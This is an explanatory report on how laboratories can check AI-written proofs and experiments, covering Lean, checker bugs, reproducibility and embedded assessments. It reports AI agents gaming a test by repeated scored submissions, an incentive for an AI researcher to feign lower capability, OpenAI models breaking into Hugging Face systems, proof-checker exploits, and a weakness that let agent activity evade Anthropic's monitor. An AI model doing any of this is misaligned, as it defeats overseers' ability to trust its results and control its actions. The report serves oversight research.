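Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof takes an argument all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This involves so many steps that people usually leave the checking to a computer program called a proof assistant. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which the computer scientist Leo de Moura introduced in 2013.

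### How Lean checks a proof

The home page of Lean has a short example, a proof that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. The author begins with a definition. A number n is prime if

1 < n, and no k with 1 < k < n divides n.

Next comes the statement:

for every n > 1, there is a k such that k is prime and k divides n.

The rest is the derivation. If n is prime, it is its own prime factor. Otherwise some smaller number above 1 divides n, and the same argument applies to that number. The numbers keep shrinking, so the argument must end at a prime.

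A proof's author can leave routine steps to a search tool. Lean turns the result into a complete derivation and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks each step against fixed rules. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so the kernel checks a proof much as a programming language checks that a variable holds a number and not a word. The kernel rejects a wrong step whether a mathematician, a search tool or an AI system wrote it. De Moura (2026), in *The State of Lean*, adds that users can export proofs and check them independently.

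Authors can also add axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. A careful reader therefore has Lean list the axioms a proof relies on.

The definitions need more attention. Suppose the example's definition of a prime omitted the condition 1 < n. Then 1 would count as prime, because no whole number lies between 1 and itself. Since 1 divides everything, the theorem would be trivial, and the kernel would accept a proof of a line or two.

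Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of the opposite mistake. It states Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3, without excluding 0, which Lean counts as a whole number. This version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody can prove it and the author will soon notice. Mistakes that make a theorem easier are more dangerous, because the theorem can still be proved.

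### The proofs of autumn 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture is roughly that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so the focusing at a typical moment is much milder than at the worst one. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and a Lean version the next day. The result also settles two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension.

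In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which concerns two ways of turning a grid of numbers into one number. For a 2 × 2 grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, the determinant remains easy to compute. The theorem says that the permanent does not: the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of n, the number of rows. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's lower bound as

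2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))),

where Ω hides an unspecified constant. A fixed power n^c equals 2^(c log n), with the logarithm in base 2, and (log n)^(4/3) eventually overtakes c log n however large c is.

张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that no mathematician had checked Anthropic's proof in full by hand when these proofs came out. Aaronson (2026) nevertheless writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Lean certifies both proofs to a standard well above what journals normally demand.

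That certainty applies only to the exact statement. Because of the hidden constant, the theorem does not give the number of operations a 100 × 100 grid needs. The Lean version of a result can also differ from the written one. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper, but still refutes the hypothesis.

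The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, shows how a receiver can deal with a proof that nobody could read. On November 20, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof with 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. They confirmed that:

- the formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
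- the code compiles.
- the code proves that statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two tools compared it with what Alpöge had proved.
- the proof is valid. Several checkers, by different authors and in different programming languages, accepted it.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker processed the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

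The important precaution was that the receivers supplied the statement to be proved. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers on October 6 offered less protection. According to Xena, about 45 percent of the papers had some Lean code, but for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, while the accompanying code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could have wrongly concluded that the main result had been checked.

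### When the checker has a flaw

A useless training method will probably pass a test by luck if it is tried enough times, but a sound proof checker will reject every attempt to prove a false theorem. The laboratory therefore does not need to know how many attempts were made. If the checker has a flaw, however, an AI researcher who makes many attempts may find it.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. According to Lean's developers, quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar produced it with AI assistance, and it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. The developers released a fix an hour after receiving a bug report.

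A second checker is a good precaution because two programs would rarely fail together by accident, but it is weaker against an author who is looking for holes. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a popular independent checker, nanoda, did not share the kernel's bug. But it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a stronger defense, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Breitner's version, con-leche, was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked to, so the danger is still theoretical.

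Checking a proof can also take a lot of computing power. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A laboratory can easily afford such a machine, but an outside reviewer might have to borrow one from whoever sent the proof.

### Proofs that people have to judge

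Without a formal version of a proof, someone has to read the argument to check it. Feldman and Karbasi (2025, *Gödel Test*) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 five fairly easy conjectures in optimization. It produced nearly correct proofs for three of them, one of which refuted what Feldman and Karbasi had conjectured. It failed on the other two, but its arguments looked convincing until Feldman and Karbasi went through the details. GPT-5's results are weak evidence of what AI can prove today, but errors still go unnoticed. OpenAI had to withdraw three papers from its October release because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean version.

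Some of the new papers are also very hard to read. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for many years toward a proof of the unique games conjecture. Moshkovitz found the paper containing OpenAI's proof impossible to read without help from AI. It seems that nobody understood the proof at that point, and that confidence in it rested on the Lean certificate.

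Human graders also mark correct answers wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics and compared their final answers with human solutions. They first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors. An AI researcher trained on marks like these may learn to repeat the graders' errors.

A machine-checked proof establishes that a theorem is true but doesn't explain why. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen makes this complaint about an AI-written proof in quantum information. OpenAI seems to accept the point, since its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data". A reader who only needs the theorem can do without the explanation, but a laboratory probably needs it to judge whether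 a safety result would hold for its next model.

### From a theorem to an AI system

Suppose the laboratory asks for a proof that its retrained model does not deceive. To state Chen and colleagues' definition of deception mathematically, the AI researcher needs a proxy for the model's private knowledge, and might use the model's answer when nobody is pressuring it.

Let Q be a list of questions and P a list of prompts that put the model under pressure. Write f(q) for the model's answer to question q alone, and f(p, q) for its answer after prompt p. The AI researcher proves that

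f(p, q) = f(q) for every p in P and every q in Q.

If the model's weights are fixed and its answers involve no randomness, this is a precise mathematical claim, and someone could prove it by checking every pair. But it is much weaker than "this system will not deceive". A model that tells the same lies with and without pressure satisfies the equation, and so does one that answers "yes" to everything. The model might also behave differently on questions outside Q, or mislead people with true statements. And f describes only the model, while the released product may have memory, web access and later updates.

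The specification gap is the difference between the statement formally proved and the property people care about. A better proof assistant does not narrow this gap, because it only checks proofs of a statement someone has already written.

Even in pure mathematics, getting the formal statement right can be the hard part. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, relies on definitions that take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions. Mathematicians at least agree on what the terms in these statements mean, but "deceive" has no agreed mathematical definition.

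The gap between what is proved and what users want is much smaller when the property is itself about symbols. Breitner's checker is an ordinary program, and "never accepts a false theorem" is almost exactly what its users want. A laboratory could ask for similar proofs about the software around an AI researcher, for example that the logging program records every run before it starts. Such a proof would make the registry of the AI researcher's experiments more reliable, though it would not establish anything about the AI researcher's motives.

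### The dispute over guaranteed safety

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) proposed extending proofs to an AI system's effects on the world. Their approach combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification in that model. For an AI system that runs a chemical plant, the world model would describe how heat and pressure respond to the valves, and the specification might set a maximum pressure.

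A machine-checked proof covers every situation that the world model allows, including those nobody thought of, whereas tests cover only the situations that testers try. A capable system might also recognize a test and behave well until it ends, but a proof holds whatever the system intends. Because a machine checks the proof, even an AI that nobody trusts could write it.

The guarantee is only as good as the other two parts, however. Suppose the proof shows that the chance of violating the specification is at most ε if the world behaves as the model says. Let δ be the chance that the world departs from the model in a way that matters, and σ the chance of a harm that the specification does not count. Then

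chance of harm ≤ ε + δ + σ.

If ε is one in a million but δ is 5 percent, the laboratory can show only that the chance of harm is at most about 5 percent. Further work on the proof would barely change that figure.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that a proof gives certainty about symbols, but applying it to the physical world depends on a model and on measurements. Dickson adds that the AI dangers that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, involve systems like the human body that are too complex to model well enough, and doubts that AI will help much with such models until it is too late.

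AI has since made proofs far easier to write. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took some 20 years of human work and about 500,000 lines. Anthropic's AI wrote its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. AI-written proofs can be padded (editing cut one from 500,000 lines to about 200,000), but the gain in speed is still very large. The shortage of people to write proofs is therefore a much weaker objection to Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal than it was in 2024.

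Faster theorem provers do not answer Dickson's main objection, which concerned models of the physical world, because they do not supply facts such as a reaction rate or how a virus spreads. The proposal therefore looks most promising for systems with a narrow job in a well-understood setting, such as the chemical plant. For a general assistant that talks to people, δ and σ would have to cover how people react to what they read and everything that might count as harm.

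### Proving things about a trained network

Another approach is to prove facts about the network itself rather than the outside world. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to pick out the largest of a few numbers. They used 102 proof strategies to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy.

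The most direct strategy is to run the network on every possible input. With four numbers that can each take 64 values, there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. This gives the exact accuracy, and computers can now check proofs with that many lines. But a language model that reads just 100 words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs, so a proof about it could not try them one by one.

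Shorter proofs rely on mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what algorithm a network's weights implement. If a small network finds the largest number by counting larger numbers more heavily, a proof can show that this mechanism usually works, then bound how far the rest of the network could disturb it. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more such understanding, and that more accurate understanding gave better bounds. The Riemann proof, by contrast, could convince readers who understood none of it.

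The difficulty was noise, the many small irregularities in a trained network that have no apparent pattern. A short proof has to assume the worst case for all of them at once. These assumed errors add up through the network, so the proved accuracy can fall far below the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues identified this as a key obstacle, and a larger network has more steps over which the errors can build up.

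Even a perfect bound of this kind would describe only how often a network picks the largest number. To apply the method to deception, the laboratory would need to replace "largest" with a definition of deception, which brings back the specification gap.

### Who chooses the theorem

A sender can also be selective about what it proves. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems before the October release and published results on 372. The failures do not weaken any of the proofs, but they matter to someone judging the model. Willison noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) that OpenAI put the cost of each result in an August release at under $2,000 without saying how many attempts had failed. If nine in ten had failed at the same price, each success would have cost up to $20,000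 with the failures included. OpenAI did publish figures on attempted problems with the October release.

An AI researcher working on safety could try to prove 50 properties of a training method and report only the three that were easiest to prove. All three theorems would be true, but the laboratory might overestimate the method. The laboratory can prevent this by writing the statements itself before the work starts, as it would register a test. It then has to judge which statements matter, because a proof assistant can't.

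It also has to decide what to make of a statement that comes back without a proof. Suppose the laboratory thinks a safety bound is equally likely to be true or false, and the AI researcher manages to prove one in ten true bounds of this difficulty. If it reports no proof, the chance that the bound is true falls only from 50 percent to

0.9 / (0.9 + 1) = 47%.

If an AI researcher could prove nine in ten true bounds, the lack of a proof would lower the chance that its bound is true to 9 percent. An AI researcher that wants others to accept a bound it hasn't proved therefore has a reason to seem less capable than it is.

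## What a reproducible experiment establishes

A machine-checked theorem stays true however many failed attempts came before it, but it may have little bearing on how a trained model behaves. Experiments measure that behavior directly, but chance and selection can distort the results. Most of what an AI researcher reports about a training method will be experimental, and its checkable evidence will usually be code and data that let the laboratory repeat the experiment.

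### What a rerun can settle

Suppose an AI researcher reports that its method against deception scores 0.59 on the familiar tests and that the result is reproducible. "Reproducible" could mean any of four things.

| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The code gives this number | Rerunning the same code with the same data and seed |
| The number recurs on new seeds | Retraining several times with seeds the AI researcher did not choose |
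| The effect holds on new data and models | Testing on data and models that played no part in developing the method |
| The measure tracks the property of interest | No rerun can settle this; it takes other evidence about the property, and judgment |

A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the order in which a model sees its training examples. Suppose the method's score varies across seeds in a normal distribution with an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05. An AI researcher that tries 20 seeds and reports the best will get about 0.59. If the laboratory reruns the code with the reported seed, it will also get 0.59. Nobody has fabricated anything, but the laboratory should expect only 0.50 when it uses the method itself. Four runs with seeds it chooses itself would probably reveal the difference.

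Rerunning an experiment with new seeds does not remove the luck that comes from the choice of test questions. A model that would answer half of all possible questions correctly will typically score about 3.5 percentage points too high or too low on a test of 200 questions. An AI researcher that picks the best of many methods will tend to pick one that happens to suit those 200, and retraining with new seeds leaves the questions the same. A rerun also repeats any mistake in the scoring program.

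### Nine agents and two researchers

Two studies Anthropic published in 2026 show how far AI researchers' experiments can go toward settling these claims. In the April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 to work out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

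The weak model had about half a billion parameters and the strong one about four billion. In the main task, a model had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The measure was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Here the teacher is the weak model, the student is the strong model trained on the teacher's judgments, and the ceiling is the strong model trained on the correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the student 75 percent, and the ceiling 80 percent, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

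Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could invent new methods.

The agents could not see the test answers, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test into a validation set, which is data used to choose among models. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many seeds, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. The agents also raised their scores in other ways that made no progress on the problem, and Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten over hundreds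 of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully.

A lucky random seed can produce a model that really is a little better, or one that happens to suit the test questions. A laboratory can keep the first kind of gain if it uses that exact model, but it can't count on either kind if it applies the method to another model.

Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' ideas on new tasks, judging whether mathematics answers and code were correct. They adjusted settings but did not change the methods. The agents' best idea worked on both tasks. The other relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, so it worked on mathematics but failed on code, where those guesses were much worse. The successes are the study's best evidence that the agents found real improvements, because the search had not used these tasks and so lucky seeds on the chat data cannot explain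 the results.

The results at production scale were weaker. Wen and colleagues applied another of the top ideas, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap, to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. The method estimates which of the teacher's judgments are wrong, partly from the strong model's own opinions, and trains on corrected ones. The best version improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues tried only one simple way of asking for the larger model's opinions, and they suspect they drew them out poorly. The result is compatible with a small benefit or none, so it doesn't show whether the idea works at that scale.

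The study also shows that new data may be too similar to the original data to be a good test. On the mathematics and coding tasks, some methods exploited accidental patterns in the data. They still scored well on test questions that Wen and colleagues had deliberately made different, for example by making them harder, evidently because the same patterns were present in those questions too.

### A hidden test for ten alignment failures

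The August study by Chen and colleagues, the source of the example of a training method against deception, tested generalization more strictly. The evaluator kept the held-out data under a separate user account that the AI researchers' programs had no permission to read, and it returned only overall scores. The researchers knew which familiar tests they had to improve on, but not what the hidden test was.

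The top-ranked methods' success on all ten hidden tests is unlikely to be luck. If the methods had no effect beyond the familiar tests, and each had an even chance of beating the untrained model, all ten would do so only about once in 1,000 times. Some hidden tests were more demanding than others. The test for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in material it is processing, used a new setting where the model uses tools, while the test for power seeking used new games from the same collection.

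Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how easily a method can fail on new data. They had one team of AI researchers improve a model on a single test of prompt injection. The winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that test. On two other tests it closed 2.0 percent and −11.9 percent, the negative figure meaning that it made the model worse. They then repeated the experiment with three teams on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. Every team improved on its own test, but the winning methods made almost no difference on average on tests the teams had not used. A laboratory that reran any of these methods on its original test would have confirmed a large gain.

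A hidden test also loses its value once someone uses it to choose a method. For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked the leading method with the best hidden-test score for further checks. They note that this made the hidden test a validation set, so they relied on a different test, Petri. In Petri, an AI auditor invents new scenarios and converses with the model, and an AI judge rates the worst behavior in each conversation from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer.

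For two failures, they audited methods from different parts of the ranking.

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The winning method against deception did no better in the audit than a method from the middle of the ranking. The method near the bottom had improved scores on every familiar test, yet it did worse in the audit than no training at all. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods for each of two failures are too few to show whether the gains really level off, but a laboratory should still be wary of spending much to gain the last few points on a leaderboard. The winning method made the model less deceptive, but a score of 5.7 is still far from the safe end of the scale.

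The tests of the models' other abilities ruled out a collapse, as Chen and colleagues say, but not a substantial loss. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that caused a statistically clear drop in general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. But each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as clear. Instruction-following scores fell under the reported method in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

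The system froze the paper describing each method before any results came in, so that nobody could rewrite the rationale to fit the score. These papers also make reruns easier, because a monitoring program compared each one with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the run.

### The best of 150 against the best of four

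For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety. Each person could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the AIs took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the humans.

The humans were at a serious disadvantage because they could not test or revise their ideas. A method scored zero if it failed to improve any one of the familiar tests or harmed general abilities too much, and without seeing their scores, the humans could not fix either problem. On three of the seven failures, every human idea scored zero. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

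Reporting the best of roughly 150 scored methods could also introduce a large upward bias. Suppose that human and AI ideas were equally good on average and that their scores were normally distributed with the same variance. The best of the roughly four human ideas per failure would score about one standard deviation above the average, while the best of 150 AI ideas would score about 2.6 above it. The AI researchers would therefore win easily just because they tried more ideas.

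Trying 150 ideas finds a better method if some ideas really are better than others, but if the scores vary mostly through noise, the advantage will disappear on a new test. The hidden-test scores played no part in the ranking, so they help separate these explanations, and they suggest that a good part of the improvement was real. They do not make the comparison with the humans fairer, because the humans still had only one try per idea.

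Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment close to production scale. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 percent on a Petri audit covering all ten failures. The released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. This result is more encouraging than the 0.5-point gain in the April study, but Sonnet 5 used the audit to choose among its attempts, so the 65 percent does not measure performance on an unfamiliar test.

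### How often readers get the evidence

Both studies came with public code, so outsiders can rerun the experiments on small open models, but not the production-scale ones, which used Anthropic's internal systems and, in the August study, an unreleased version of a model.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed the papers and released materials for 24 AI systems that do research. Most of these systems work on AI or machine learning, but not specifically on alignment. Developers had released code for 83 percent of the systems, and for 67 percent they disclosed how many attempts they made and how they selected the results. They had released seeds or traces (step-by-step records of what a system did) for only 38 percent.

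These percentages correspond to 20, 16 and 9 systems. At least seven developers therefore described their selection of results without releasing the seeds or traces that would help a reader check the description. Without that evidence, a developer can say a result was the best of five just as easily when it is false as when it is true. The survey counts missing seeds and missing traces together, although missing traces are the bigger problem, since a laboratory rerunning an experiment would rather choose its own seeds.

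Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code still runs, so the share of systems whose numbers a reader could reproduce may be well below 83 percent. The figure for selection is less reliable than the one for code. When a second person classified ten of the systems from their abstracts, the two people agreed 90 percent of the time about released materials but only 60 percent about selection.

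Readers of alignment research may rarely get independent checks. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. With so few papers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share that cite such a check runs from 0 to 27.8 percent. Navaie concludes that the practice cannot be common, but the interval includes rates above one paper in four. It also accounts only for sampling error, although Navaie classified all the papers alone and a paper cannot cite a replication done after its publication. A larger study with two readers is under way.

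### Complete run logs

With a complete log, the laboratory could see everything the AI researcher tried. Human researchers seldom keep one, but Wen and colleagues note that AI researchers record every negative result and dead end by default. The laboratory could then see that a score was the best of 20 seeds and estimate the score to expect from another seed.

*EPOCH* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system of the same name, built around a log that the system can add to but not rewrite. The log keeps failures as well as successes. Each entry identifies the exact program tested and the exact scoring program, and gives the score, the computing resources used and the reason for any failure. The log also separates ideas that failed from runs that crashed, which would help an AI researcher that had an innocent reason for not reporting a result.

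When the search ends, EPOCH freezes the chosen result and tests it once more, so the final test cannot influence the choice. On 12 programming tasks, EPOCH averaged 0.65 during the search and its strongest competitor averaged 0.53, a lead of 0.12. When Guo and colleagues tested frozen programs from seven tasks on new inputs, the average lead over that competitor was 0.04. The two comparisons cover different sets of tasks, so choosing programs by their search scores may not explain the whole difference, but the 0.04 lead is the safer guide to performance on new inputs.

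The laboratory still has to trust that the log is complete and accurate. It can test completeness by comparing the log with its computer use. If the log lists 1,600 half-hour runs but the chips were busy for 900 hours, 100 hours are unaccounted for, enough for 200 more runs. It can test accuracy by rerunning a random sample of entries, including some of the supposed crashes. Navaie recommends logs that reveal tampering. One way to make them is to include in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one, which will no longer match if that previous entry is changed. This method can't detect an entry that was false when the system wrote it.

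### Certifying a discovery

Even a complete log may not show whether the experiments contributed anything. An AI researcher might run 87 experiments and then report a method that it could have written down at the start. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) propose a test for this, the Discovery Certification Protocol, in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*.

The researcher first registers the task, the budget and the scoring rule. The protocol then has three stages:

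- An evaluator scores the final result on sealed data and confirms that it is a useful improvement on a baseline.
- Fresh copies of the AI system try to match the score. They get the same starting information, budget and web pages as the original, but none of its experimental results. If any copy succeeds by any valid method, the claim of discovery fails.
- An optional comparison gives some copies true experimental feedback and others uninformative messages, to measure how much the feedback helps.

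In one trial, the AI system had to work out how four on-or-off choices in a data analysis affected its accuracy on measurements of yacht hulls. There were 16 combinations. The system started with results for two, measured eight more and predicted the other six. Its completed table scored 0.77. None of 96 fresh copies came within the permitted 0.05 of that score, and the best reached 0.46. With no successes in 96 attempts, the upper limit on a copy's chance of success, at 99 percent confidence, is

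1 − 0.01^(1/96) = 4.7%.

A second trial, on radar data, also had no successes in 96 attempts. These passes are weaker evidence than they seem because the evaluator copied the eight measured values into the original system's table, while the fresh copies had only the two starting results. The test also cannot rule out rare successes. If one copy in 100 could match the result, 96 attempts would find at least one match only 62 percent of the time.

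For a laboratory, the more useful finding is how often fresh copies of the system could match the original score. When Ning and colleagues let these copies take measurements and see the true results, only 9 of 30 matched it in the yacht trial, and 16 of 30 in the radar trial. The original scores were genuine, but in the yacht trial the same system would usually have fallen short if it had started again. This matters little to a laboratory that wants to use one finished method, but a great deal to one that expects the AI researcher to find a comparable method for every new model.

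The protocol assumes that the researcher may be trying to cheat, so it calls for an independent authority to approve the registration, hold the sealed data and secure the records. In these trials, Ning and colleagues did all this themselves and issued no formal certificates. A reader can recalculate their decisions from the saved records but has to trust that the records are authentic.

### Evidence that cannot be public

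Some evidence is dangerous or commercially sensitive. A study of jailbreaks, for instance, may contain prompts that would help an attacker. Navaie proposes a disclosure ladder with four levels:

- The researchers publish the code, data and tests.
- They publish most of the material, remove the sensitive parts and record why.
- They share the sensitive material only with vetted outsiders, who can try to replicate the result or break it.
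- They announce now that the material exists and why they are withholding it, and release it when the danger has passed.

At every level, readers learn that something is missing, so they can take the gap into account. They cannot easily tell whether the stated reason is genuine, because "too dangerous to publish" can also be an excuse for hiding a bad result. Navaie would have a committee decide what to withhold, with at least one safety reviewer who did not work on the study and one outside expert. The members would sign a public entry listing the kinds of material withheld and a date for reconsidering the decision. Readers would know who made the decision, but they would have to trust the committee's judgment about material they cannot see.

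### Assessors inside the laboratory

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements in which independent evaluators work inside an AI developer with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators can use internal systems, read documents, question staff and ask for more when an answer seems incomplete. They may also notice omissions by comparing what the developer tells them with what they see.

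In the first such assessment, in March 2026, a staff member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one, changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR judged that this weakness would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's systems. A laboratory that relies on automatic logs faces the same risk, since someone who reads only the log cannot tell what it failed to record.

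In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They found limitations in the first set of transcripts and obtained a fuller one. But they could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An assessor with good access can therefore have the same problem as the laboratory, which is that there are too many records to read without relying on an AI system to summarize them.

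The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded assessments. Charnock and colleagues recommend that these run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report, but not findings that are merely unfavorable. The evaluators would say whether the removals affected their conclusions. The public would still have to trust that the evaluators were competent and independent, and few organizations can do this work.

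Charnock and colleagues also mention that a contract could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings. This might persuade reluctant developers to take part, but it could also let a developer arrange several assessments and quietly withdraw from the unfavorable ones. Announcing each assessment before it begins would prevent this, much as registration prevents a company from hiding a failed drug trial.

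## Conceptual arguments and overall safety verdicts

An evaluator inside a laboratory may find a missing transcript, but someone still has to interpret the complete set. Suppose the AI researcher with the training method against deception reports every run, and its scores hold up on hidden tests. Its report concludes that the method has removed the model's tendency to deceive, so the model will stay honest when it has access to the laboratory's internal systems. The laboratory can check all the scores, but it can't safely test the conclusion by giving a possibly deceptive model real power, so it has to judge the report's argument instead.

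Laboratories also rely on arguments to decide which dangers to study and whether their overall evidence justifies releasing a system. Hard evidence is scarcest for these parts of alignment research.

### How people judge research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can judge it. For some research, they only need to see whether a number went up, such as the share of questions that a model answers honestly. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, the questions are fuzzier, such as how to interpret an experiment, but people can keep testing their answers with new experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy and forecasts of the long-term future, where people disagree much more widely and persistently than in the natural sciences.

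This classification depends on how people can check a claim, not on how much thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions, so Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research. Claims can also become easier to check over time. Early writing about deceptive AI was mostly argument, and researchers could test some of its hypotheses only once more capable models existed.

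Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI that matches the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances, mostly by doing much more of the empirical work they already do. But he thinks assessing the overall safety of such an AI is partly conceptual, so even a laboratory that did only empirical research would have to make a conceptual judgment before releasing anything.

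### Whether judging is easier than producing

Much of the hope for delegating alignment research to AI rests on people often being able to recognize a good answer that they could not have found themselves. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, proposed building an AI system just good enough to help develop better alignment techniques, instead of trying to solve the whole problem at once. In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he argued that evaluating academic research, including alignment research, is easier than producing it. He accepted that there are exceptions outside research, such as signatures, where it is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a scribble is your signature.

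In the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike distinguished a strong and a weak claim about how well people can evaluate alignment proposals. The strong claim is that people can tell good proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. Rejecting some good ones would matter much less, because an AI system can produce more. Leike thought the strong claim was probably false. The weak claim is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. Leike was fairly optimistic that this would be enough to supervise AI systems that do alignment research better than people can.

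In the same discussion, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that an AI system rewarded for promising proposals will also learn to write proposals that fool the reviewer. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the size of this problem varies by field. Mathematicians and physicists recognize good work far more easily than they produce it, while in some other fields everything depends on complicated judgments. Christiano placed alignment in between. Wentworth answered that evaluation is easy in mathematics and physics because those fields have precise, reliable definitions of what they study, which alignment does not yet have.

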